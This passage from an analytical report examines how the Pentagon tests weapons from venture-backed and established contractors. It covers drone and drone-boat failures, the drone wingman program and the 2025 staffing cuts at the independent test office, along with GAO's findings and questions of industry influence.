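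Open competitions attracted younger companies with fewer defense contracts, but that does not fully explain the benefits. These were not limited to young or small companies and also appeared among companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Congress has since required every part of the Pentagon with such a program to hold open competitions.

This is good evidence for letting companies propose solutions, but we can learn little from it about removing checks, because both kinds of competition used the same review process and differed mainly in who defined the product. Howell and colleagues also did not measure whether the products were safe or performed well in tests. They treated a later contract as a sign that the military had adopted a company's technology, but the Pentagon can adopt technology that works badly.

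The Pentagon can open a competition to newcomers and still test their products, as it did in the small drone contest at Fort Benning. The cost rules that discourage start-ups do little to show whether a drone works, so Congress could relax them and keep the tests.

Anduril won its first government contract, an open award from this Air Force program, in 2019. Seven years later, the company beat Lockheed Martin for the Army's data layer.

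## Venture capital and the test record of the new firms

Anduril grew quickly partly because investors paid for factories and products before the Pentagon had ordered them. Such investors also influence how much a company tests its products, and when.

### What investors expect

A venture capital fund usually lasts about ten years. Its managers raise money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, invest most of it in the first few years, and must return it with any profit by the end. To do that, they sell their shares in the companies to the public, to another company or to later investors. A fund that backed Anduril at its founding in 2017 would normally close around 2027, though many funds extend their terms. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports that Palmer Luckey, one of Anduril's founders, has said the company plans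 to sell shares to the public.

Most of a venture fund's profit comes from a few companies. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies and 19 of them fail completely. If its stake in the last one grows 50-fold, the fund still turns $200 million into $500 million. Its managers would therefore rather put $10 million into a company with a one in ten chance of growing 50-fold, worth $50 million on average, than into one with a nine in ten chance of doubling, worth $18 million. The Pentagon needs drones that work, so it might well prefer the second company.

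Young companies also have to show progress before their cash runs out. A company that has $60 million and spends $5 million a month will run out of money in a year. A six-month test program would take half of that time, while a first contract might bring in new investors. Anduril's latest valuation was about 41 times its 2025 revenue. If investors applied the same ratio to new business, a contract worth $10 million a year would add $410 million to the company's valuation.

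This makes demonstrations attractive. A company giving a demonstration chooses conditions in which its product will probably work, whereas a good tester looks for conditions in which it fails.

### Who pays when a product fails

Anduril's founders wanted to develop products in-house and sell them off the shelf instead of waiting for Pentagon contracts, according to Arena Magazine. In testimony to a House committee, the company said it was "spending our own money."

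Supporters of this approach can argue that it encourages testing and spares taxpayers the cost of failed products. Investors who could lose $100 million on a drone that doesn't work have good reason to want faults found early. Established companies can also take this risk. Northrop Grumman financed its own drone wingman, which the Air Force did not choose, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026). Taxpayers may still pay for some failures indirectly, because investors expect profits on successful products to cover the losses on failed ones.

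Critics can reply that investors reward a company for getting its products to the military early, while other people bear many of the consequences of any remaining faults. Once the Pentagon has bought 1,000 drones, a fault in them is partly the Pentagon's problem, and the soldiers who use them may get hurt no matter who paid to develop them.

Investors carry most of the risk of a new product until the Pentagon orders it, and the government carries much of the risk afterwards. Private investment therefore protects the public best when the Pentagon waits for good test results before ordering.

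### Drone boats that stopped

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Some boats rejected their instructions and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. More than a dozen boats stopped, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Military personnel worked through the night to tow them to shore, finishing at 9 a.m.

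The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but in a routine follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of continuous safety and security violations and of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that such exercises were the right place for problems to surface and that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed.

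A drone boat that stops when it cannot follow an order can still be a hazard, though it is usually safer than one that keeps going. In July 2025, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and a second one hit it, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters identified the builders as venture-backed Saronic and its rival BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

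The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, an established defense company that supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. It did not explain the pause or say whose software had failed, and L3Harris defended the safety of its product. BlackSea was already producing dozens of boats a month, so the Navy could have many boats with the same fault by the time testers found it.

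### Crashes in Air Force and Army tests

In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Altius, a winged Anduril drone that can carry munitions, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled down in a separate test soon afterwards. The Air Force recorded both crashes in an unpublished test summary, which Reuters obtained for its article *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

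On the same day, the Pentagon announced an order for more Altius drones worth up to $50 million. The order clearly did not depend on that day's results, but this does not prove that officials ignored the crashes. They usually prepare such orders well in advance, and the contract also covered testing and training.

Anduril called the failures isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Those hours do not give a failure rate, because Anduril did not provide the results of the flights and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. Anduril also described a different Altius problem. During routine checks at another site, its engineers found that a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. They paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone successfully two days later.

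The Army had trouble with the Ghost X, a small Anduril surveillance drone that resembles a helicopter. During an exercise in Hohenfels, Germany, in early 2025, one spun out of control and crashed near soldiers. The crash became public because someone posted a video. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. A spokesman for the Army's 10th Mountain Division, which took part in the exercise, said the drone had performed strongly in varied weather but needed better power management in extreme cold.

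Anduril answered with figures from one of the division's brigades, which had flown the Ghost X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties. If only one sortie had ended in a crash, the Army could rule out a crash rate above about 1.2 percent in similar conditions. But Chomsky reports no crash count from the company. Anduril also said that the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents than units without the drone, which is hard to interpret without knowing how effectiveness was measured.

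The Wall Street Journal reported two more incidents from August 2025. A mechanical problem damaged the engine of Anduril's drone wingman before a planned flight test, and one of the company's interceptor drones crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. In 2026, an older Anduril Dive-LD underwater drone was "dead in the water" near the Strait of Hormuz before Iran took it, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*.

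### American drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tested American drones against an enemy who was trying to make them fail. Toh and Ayoub write that drones from US start-ups made frequent errors, were difficult to repair and could not cope with fairly basic jamming. Adam Bry, who runs the American drone maker Skydio, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that US drones of every class had a reputation in Ukraine for not working as well as other drones.

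Anduril sent about 40 of its original Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war. According to Reuters, they struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. A person with direct knowledge said that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. American testers could probably have found some of these weaknesses by jamming the drones on a range at home, before Ukrainian soldiers discovered them in combat.

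Anduril replied that everyone had trouble with jamming at first, and that many drones in Ukraine hit their targets only 10 to 15 percent of the time. Its engineers worked alongside Ukrainian units and redesigned the Ghost, and the company delivered the Ghost X to the front in December 2023. Anduril says the new model met updated performance standards in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests.

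Some independent evidence supports the claim that Anduril's products improved. In 2025 Britain announced a contract worth about $40 million to send Altius drones to Ukraine, and its defense ministry later said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. Luckey has claimed that Altius destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing secrecy laws, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

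### The memo on the Army's command system

The Army's new command network is called Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. In 2025 Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. The prototype was working in a field test eight weeks later.

On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, rated it "very high risk" in an internal memo. Any authorized user could reach all of its applications and data, including secrets above their clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It was also running outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that the Army still needed to assess. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably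 gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

In Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the problems as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, largely supported the companies. He told Stone in early October that engineers had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

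In some ways this is a good example of testing. An official outside the companies had enough access to find the flaws, described them bluntly and got most of them fixed before the Army bought the system widely. The public learned about the flaws only because the memo leaked. On September 30, a few days before the press reported it, Anduril had published an article about a live-fire exercise in which artillery crews using the system were faster than crews using older equipment. Both accounts could be true, because comparing the crews' speed would not reveal that the system let a private open a general's files.

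The Army has since made security checks more continuous. In August 2026 officials said every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before the Army uses it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army Cyber Command also assesses the system's defenses during its tests. By then the Army had chosen Anduril's Lattice as the system's data layer, nine months after Chiulli's memo.

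### Two ways to test a drone wingman

The Air Force's drone wingman program allows a more direct comparison, because an established company and a venture-backed one both built prototypes for it. The established company, General Atomics, made the Predator and Reaper drones. It is privately owned and is not one of the five big prime contractors.

| Event | General Atomics' YFQ-42A | Anduril's YFQ-44A |
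|---|---|---|
| First flight | August 2025, remotely piloted | October 31, 2025, semi-autonomous |
| Crash in flight testing | April 6, 2026 | None publicly known |
| Production contract | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| First missile fired at a simulated target | November 2026 | By mid-July 2026 |

General Atomics flies every new aircraft by remote control first, to collect better data and reduce risk. Anduril decided to skip this step with its drone wingman. Its vice president Diem Salmon said there was "no stick and throttle." An operator would press a button, and software would handle takeoff, a planned route and landing while people on the ground supervised. The company expected this to let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). Anduril carried out the first flight this way (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone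 wingman begins flight tests*).

Having software fly the untried aircraft was less radical than it sounds, because following a planned route is far easier for software than deciding how to fight. It also saved Anduril the time needed to perfect a remote-control mode that the finished aircraft does not need. But if the aircraft handles in a way the developers did not foresee, software may respond badly where a remote pilot could improvise.

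A YFQ-42A built by General Atomics, the more cautious company, crashed shortly after takeoff near a company-owned airport in the California desert, injuring nobody. A safety review by the Air Force and General Atomics found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The company had designed the autopilot specifically for the prototype, its president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. It corrected the software and resumed flights after six weeks.

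The crash does not show that Anduril's method was better. If both aircraft had the same risk of crashing and flew equally often, a single crash would be equally likely to involve either one. It also happened seven months after the first flight, so it is weak evidence about whether to begin with remote control.

The pause in General Atomics' drone flights after a crash shows the value of having two suppliers. During the pause, ordinary airmen rather than test pilots flew Anduril's aircraft from Edwards Air Force Base. Colonel Helfrich, the program's manager, said the response to the crash justified accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk," as quoted in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. With a single supplier, the Air Force would have had to stop flying or fly an aircraft with an unexplained fault.

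The companies lead the developmental tests, while the US Air Force conducts independent evaluations at Edwards and operational assessments through a special unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. But the Air Force ordered production four months ahead of schedule, before some important tests had taken place. The main purpose of Anduril's aircraft is to work with piloted fighters. In September 2026 it had flown alongside F-35s, but the company was still working toward a true demonstration of teamwork with a piloted fighter (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). In October, four months after the production order, an F-22 pilot gave the aircraft high-level instructions in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

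The missile tests were also limited. OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) reports that Anduril's aircraft located and targeted a digital threat by itself, then fired a real missile under human supervision. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the General Atomics aircraft also fired at a digital target. Such a test can show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the data link works, but not whether the system can find and hit a real enemy jet trying to escape. A single successful launch is also compatible with almost any failure rate. The Air Force plans to buy at least 500 of these first-version aircraft by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), so it still has time to correct faults before most of the aircraft are built.

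### When established companies fail

Microsoft had far more money than any start-up when it began developing an augmented-reality headset for the Army in 2018. The headset was supposed to show soldiers maps, night vision and possible targets. In April 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the Army was asking soldiers what they thought of the headset but had not defined the minimum level of user acceptance it had to reach. The inspector general warned that the Army could waste almost $22 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use.

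Soldiers who wore the headset in a 2022 field test suffered headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Most of those affected felt ill within three hours. Congress then refused the Army's request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 headsets and provided $40 million to develop a better version. The Army had already accepted an initial batch of about 5,000.

Anduril took over Microsoft's Army headset contract in 2025 and later won $159 million to develop a prototype for the successor program. A second company, Rivet, received $195 million, so the Army again has a choice of suppliers. Anduril inherited a difficult problem, and its record with drones does not show whether it can make a headset that soldiers will tolerate wearing all day.

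Lockheed Martin's THAAD, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles, has one of the best-documented test records of any weapon built by a traditional prime contractor. Its interceptor failed to hit the target in six consecutive attempts between December 1995 and March 1999. A 1998 panel led by Larry Welch, who later reviewed SpaceX's certification, called the program's hurried testing a "rush to failure." GAO concluded in 1999 that most of the failures came from manufacturing defects rather than the difficulty of the technology. Lockheed had to pay a $15 million penalty for the sixth miss.

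The THAAD interceptor hit its target twice in the summer of 1999. Lockheed then redesigned the missile, and the Army did not activate its first THAAD unit until 2008. From 2006 to 2019, the new version hit the target in all 16 attempts, which is enough to rule out a failure rate above about 17 percent in similar tests. Lockheed's first six attempts were therefore a poor guide to its later success, but they were a good reason not to buy the early missiles in large numbers, because those missiles did not work.

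### Why the firms cannot yet be ranked

A count of published failures would be a poor measure of quality, and it would make Anduril look worse than most of its competitors. Anduril is famous, so the press looks for its failures and publishes them. It also tests a lot, with more than 200 engineers running thousands of tests a year at six sites, by its own account. Suppose one company runs 1,000 tests and fails 2 percent of them, while another runs 50 and fails 10 percent. The first has 20 failures for reporters to find and the second has only five, although the second's product fails five times as often.

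The number of failures also depends on how hard the tests are. A company that flies its drones through heavy jamming will lose more of them than one that flies only on clear days, but it will probably end up with a better drone. The newsletter Defense Tech Signals argued that test failures are part of the process and do not disqualify a product.

Published successes are also a biased sample, because companies choose them. In July 2026 Anduril said in a press release, which Seapower carried as *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), that its sensors had repeatedly detected an underwater drone. The company has also posted a video of a new drone crashing, two days after Luckey asked his followers whether it should share more from behind the scenes. Buyers cannot learn from either the release or the video how often the products fail.

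The established primes are easier to judge because government auditors and testers have published records of their large programs for decades. Anyone can count THAAD's hits and misses, but for Altius, Ghost X and Lattice, the public knows about some of the failures and not the total number of trials. To rank the new companies against the old ones, testers would have to compare similar products under the same conditions and publish all the results, as the small drone contest at Fort Benning partly did.

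The available cases do not show that venture-backed companies deliver worse products than established ones. They also give little reason to think venture finance alone explains why the Pentagon buys systems before it finishes testing them. The Army accepted thousands of headsets from Microsoft before it had one that soldiers could comfortably wear, and the Air Force ordered wingman drones early from both General Atomics and Anduril.

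## The Pentagon's independent test office and industry's influence on it

The Pentagon's test office is supposed to object when a military service wants to buy a weapon that hasn't been shown to work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed most of the office's staff in May 2025. Suppliers stood to gain from the cuts, and some critics suspect that suppliers influenced the decision. The evidence that the cuts weakened oversight is much stronger than the evidence that suppliers caused them.

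### The order of May 2025

Hegseth's order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 15 military personnel and 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive. Officials had seven days to send layoff notices to all other civilians and end all contractor support. After 60 days the office could ask for some contractors back, subject to the deputy secretary's review. Hegseth also named Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, acting director.

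Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to field the best weapons quickly. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year, or about 80 percent of the office's budget, which CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported was about $377 million.

Civilian pay can account for only a small part of that saving. Cutting 96 positions at $250,000 a year each would save $24 million. The order also removed between 100 and 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). Even 200 contractors at $500,000 each would bring the total to only $124 million. Hegseth gave no breakdown of the rest.

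The argument about redundancy has some merit. The services' test commands run the trials, while the test office mostly approves the plans and checks the results. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had expanded over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense," though he thought its work valuable. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, said the Air Force's testers might not have the clout to get a fault fixed on their own. He called the test office "the hammer" because Congress would hear from it about any service that tested poorly.

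Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. Robert Behler, who directed the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law required, especially the annual report, which ran to 498 pages for 2024. The office published the next one, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in March rather than January, after rehiring some staff.

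### How many people the office lost

Published accounts put the cut at anywhere from half to three-quarters of the staff, mainly because they count different people.

| Count before the cuts | What it covers | Number the order allowed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | Authorized civilian positions, including vacant ones | 30 | 76% |
| 118 | Civilian employees, as reported in the press | 30 | 75% |
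| 106 | Authorized civilian positions that were filled | 30 | 72% |
| 94 | 82 civilians and 12 military personnel | 45 | 52% |
| 89 | Civilian positions in the auditors' breakdown by unit | 30 | 66% |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's figures of 126 and 106. The figure of 118 comes from CBS News, and 94 comes from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO also published a figure of 89, and it described both 126 and 89 as authorized civilian positions. The reason for the difference is unclear. None of these counts includes the contractors, so they all understate how much expertise the office lost.

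### What the auditors found

GAO's June 2026 audit shows which units had losses and how far the office had recovered. The table gives GAO's count of civilian positions in each unit.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
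| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber unit had regained almost all its positions by January 2026, while the land warfare unit had only five of its original 19. The office also closed two directorates, according to Military Times. One of them had handled emerging technologies, among other subjects, so the office may have lost people who were learning how to test AI.

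Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, programs in fields they did not know, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. Lacking that expertise is a serious weakness for an office that may have to evaluate drones, since Russian jamming defeated many American drones in Ukraine.

The remaining staff also lost access to the central store of test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed the data under a support contract, and that work stopped when Hegseth ended contractor support. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data store. The staff also had less secure office space, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

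The office's deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to a two-star general, which helped them when they had to tell a military service that its test was inadequate. Lower-ranking staff now do the deputies' work on top of their own. The director told GAO that he was trying to create senior supervisory positions, though these would still be below executive rank.

The number of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Before the staff cuts, the office had about three programs for each civilian position. With 45 positions and 173 programs, it had almost four. It would have had almost six if it had kept all 265 programs, so shortening the list prevented most of the increase in workload per position. That does not prove officials shortened it for this reason. GAO found that some programs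 had finished testing, some had merged or been canceled, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight.

POGO counts a reduction from 251 programs to 152, based on the lists that the office published. GAO's totals are higher, possibly because the public lists leave out classified programs.

GAO concluded that the cuts had increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not confirm a case of this. A fault could take years to appear in combat, and a smaller test office is less likely to record it beforehand.

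### Money and unanswered questions

Congress responded in section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money in each budget for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, including money for outside research centers. The section does not set a minimum staff or budget, so the Secretary can still argue that a small request is sufficient. Congress can give the office more than the Pentagon requests.

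In a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not submitted that report by May 2026, according to Military Times.

On August 12, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth a letter with 26 questions. In the letter, which Warren's office published, they argued that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting the new funding requirement. GAO documented the staff shortage while examining the reorganization, but it did not rule on whether the budget request complied with the law. Warren and Norcross asked for answers by August 26. On August 31, Terrill described congressional leaders as still demanding them.

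Warren and Norcross asked whether the military services or defense industry representatives had helped choose which programs to drop. They had already asked about industry's role in an October 2025 letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They asked again ten months later, which suggests that they had not received a satisfactory answer.

### Reports removed from public view

Until July 30, 2026, anyone could read 25 years of the test office's annual reports on its website. The office then removed the links and moved the collection to a site that requires a military access card. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg.

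A Pentagon official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI tools to assemble detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports. The concern has some basis, because although a single unclassified report may reveal little, an AI system could compare reports on hundreds of weapons over 25 years in minutes. But removing the old reports gives little protection, because copies have circulated for years. On August 17, POGO found that the files were still accessible on the Pentagon's website to anyone who knew the address, and posted its own archive. Withholding future reports would keep more information from adversaries, but also from soldiers and voters.

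The legality of the removal is doubtful. The test office's statute requires it to give an unrestricted version only to Congress, but POGO points to another law that requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen "operational security," but POGO could not see how that would override the law.

Congress still receives the reports, so the change mostly affects outsiders. If the reports remain unavailable to the public, people will know as little about the prime contractors' new weapons as they do about Anduril's drones.

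### Who will test for the Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026 that the military would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its drone efforts. He promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, DefenseScoop). The command is to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its planners have until December 31 to consult Congress about the powers it needs to buy equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

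Nobody has publicly announced who will test the command's weapons. The best indication is an earlier order, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), which Hegseth signed on June 29. It put one official in charge of smaller drones, uncrewed boats and submarines, ground robots, and the AI software for autonomy and swarms. This portfolio manager has authority to:

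- direct the budget and choose the contracting offices
- set safety certification standards
- oversee operational testing
- decide when a system is ready for mass production
- stop the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows
- decide, once given the authority, which information about the systems is classified

The same official would therefore buy the drones, oversee their tests and control much of what others learn about the results. Congress created the independent test office in 1983 to end a similar arrangement. The order exempts current major programs, which are subject to the strictest testing laws. The test office could still add smaller programs to its oversight list, but Hegseth did not mention the office in the order.

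One argument for joining the two roles is that drone makers change their products every few weeks, and an official who holds both roles can stop an order the day after a drone fails a test. Another is that the portfolio manager reports to the deputy secretary, not to one of the services, and so has less reason to protect any one service's favorite drone. But Hegseth wrote that "speed of execution is paramount" when he ordered the Pentagon's services and agencies to support the manager. An official judged on how many drones reach the troops has a reason to accept weak evidence that they work.

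The two offices also have very different resources. Hegseth exempted the portfolio manager's staff from hiring freezes and layoffs. The manager oversees the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget request rose from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar command in June 2026. Its version would have special powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA 27*. These powers could give the command skilled testers of its own or let it avoid outside ones, depending on how Congress writes the final law.

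### What suppliers have asked for

Suppliers weakened the test office only if they wanted weaker testing, asked for it, and persuaded officials who would otherwise have left the office alone. The evidence for each of these conditions is weaker than for the one before it.

Suppliers benefit when no one independently tests their weak products, an incentive Zacharias summed up as "no testers, no failures." But they also lose a way to prove that their good products work, and most suppliers have both kinds.

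Industry's public proposals on testing are mixed. Some executives have urged the Pentagon to let experienced vendors certify their own software, which would reduce independent testing. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls for both faster purchasing and more third-party testing, and describes the test office's work on continuous evaluation of AI as a useful beginning. Scale AI could profit from more testing, since it has helped the Pentagon develop a framework for testing language models, but its proposal is still evidence that not all AI companies want less testing.

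The Pentagon has made stronger demands for speed than Scale AI did. It wants vendors to be able to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and its AI strategy makes this a primary criterion for future purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers." A team would have to run ten trials a day to complete 300 in 30 days, with no days left to prepare or study the results.

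### Lobbying and personnel moves

Lockheed Martin usually reports spending $12 million to $15 million a year on federal lobbying, and the other four big primes each report around $10 million or more. Palantir reported close to $6 million for 2024, and Anduril much less. The primes spend far more in total, but Palantir spends more relative to its size. At $13 million a year, Lockheed would spend about 17 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of its fiscal 2025 defense revenue, compared with more than $6 for Palantir. Some of Palantir's lobbying concerns civilian agencies, so the true gap is smaller.

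These lobbying totals show very little about whether companies tried to influence testing. A company must disclose which bills and issues its lobbyists worked on and which agencies they contacted, but not how much it spent on each issue or what it asked for. A firm that lobbied on the defense authorization act may have been trying to weaken test rules, strengthen them, or sell more of an unrelated product, such as helicopters.

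People have also moved between suppliers and government for decades. Mark Esper was a Raytheon lobbyist before he became Army secretary and then defense secretary in the first Trump administration. Lloyd Austin, Biden's defense secretary, came from Raytheon's board. The newer firms have similar ties. Michael Obadal left Anduril to become under secretary of the Army in 2025, and Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, became an Anduril executive. In June 2025 the Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as part-time lieutenant colonels.

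Such people often understand the technology better than career officials do, and knowing how a company tests its software may help them ask better questions about it. They may also sympathize with former colleagues or hope for a job later. None of those named here ran the test office, and Quade came to it from Navy testing.

In September 2026 Hegseth named Anduril's founder Palmer Luckey, SpaceX's Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to help direct Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare. Vincent reported that they would help identify the technologies the military needs. The appointments give two suppliers a say in what the Pentagon may buy later, but they came 16 months after the cuts to the test office and cannot have caused them.

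### Why a few large firms might lobby better

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose weaker testing would save suppliers $100 million in total, and a lobbying campaign to achieve it costs $5 million. A firm that expects a share *s* of the savings will pay for the whole campaign by itself if

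*s* × $100 million > $5 million,

which means a share above 5 percent. With four equal firms, each would gain $25 million and any one of them would find the campaign worthwhile. With 25 equal firms, each would gain $4 million, so none would pay for it alone and each would prefer to let the others do it.

If the faults that testers miss then cost the public $300 million, each of 150 million taxpayers loses $2, which is too little to justify hiring a lobbyist. Soldiers have much more at stake, but they cannot know in advance which of them will receive the faulty weapon.

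This supports the pessimistic view of concentration, because fewer and larger suppliers have more reason to lobby. But the theory predicts how hard suppliers will lobby better than whether they will succeed. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent test office, even though the Pentagon's suppliers were already large and well organized. Journalists had made the Sergeant York and similar failures famous, which gave politicians a reason to act for the public even though it had not organized. Watchdog groups such as POGO also do some of the work that individual taxpayers would not pay for.

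The theory also assumes that suppliers want the same thing. But a new firm that expects to beat an established one in a fair test would gain from stricter testing, and might lobby for it.

Established contractors may have gained more from a weaker test office than venture-backed firms such as Anduril and Palantir did. The programs that left the oversight list included the Army's next assault aircraft, which Bell, an old helicopter maker owned by Textron, is building, and large satellite and radar programs for missile warning. The office has always concentrated on major programs, most of which belong to established contractors, and many of the newer firms' products were already outside its oversight before the cuts.

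### Golden Dome and the cost-cutters

The most specific suspicion concerns Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system. Warren and Norcross cited press reports that Hegseth cut the test office in retaliation after it put Golden Dome on its oversight list. Zacharias and another former defense official suggested the motive was to field programs like Golden Dome very quickly. Warren and Norcross noted that several missile-warning programs that could support Golden Dome were among those later dropped.

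Reuters reported in April 2025 that SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril were jointly seeking part of the work on the project, though Musk said the report was not true. Musk was also the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was cutting staff across the government, until he left in late May, the same week Hegseth signed the order. In August 2025 the Pentagon acknowledged to Warren that DOGE had been involved in the internal review of redundancies.

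Musk therefore had a business interest in Pentagon contracts and led a team that took part in a review connected to the cuts, which was a conflict of interest. This does not establish that Musk knew about the plans for the test office, that DOGE proposed them, or that anyone at SpaceX wanted them. If Hegseth did retaliate over Golden Dome, he may have been protecting the president's favorite project, and the suppliers would have benefited without having to ask for the cuts.

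### Whether the cuts would have come anyway

Hegseth may simply have wanted to shrink the bureaucracy and field weapons faster, regardless of who sold them. He presented the reorganization as part of a government-wide campaign against waste, according to DefenseScoop. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon's weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions* (2025) reported that the Pentagon was trying at the time to reduce its total workforce by 5 to 8 percent. The Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by about 10 percent, or more than 78,000 people, in 2025.

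The Pentagon's failure to publish a study justifying the test office cuts was not unusual. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the department had not consistently analyzed the effects of its civilian reductions in 2025 or in earlier years. A House committee had recommended abolishing the test office in 1995, before Palantir and Anduril existed. In 2018 and 2022, under presidents of both parties, POGO warned that public access to the office's findings was declining.

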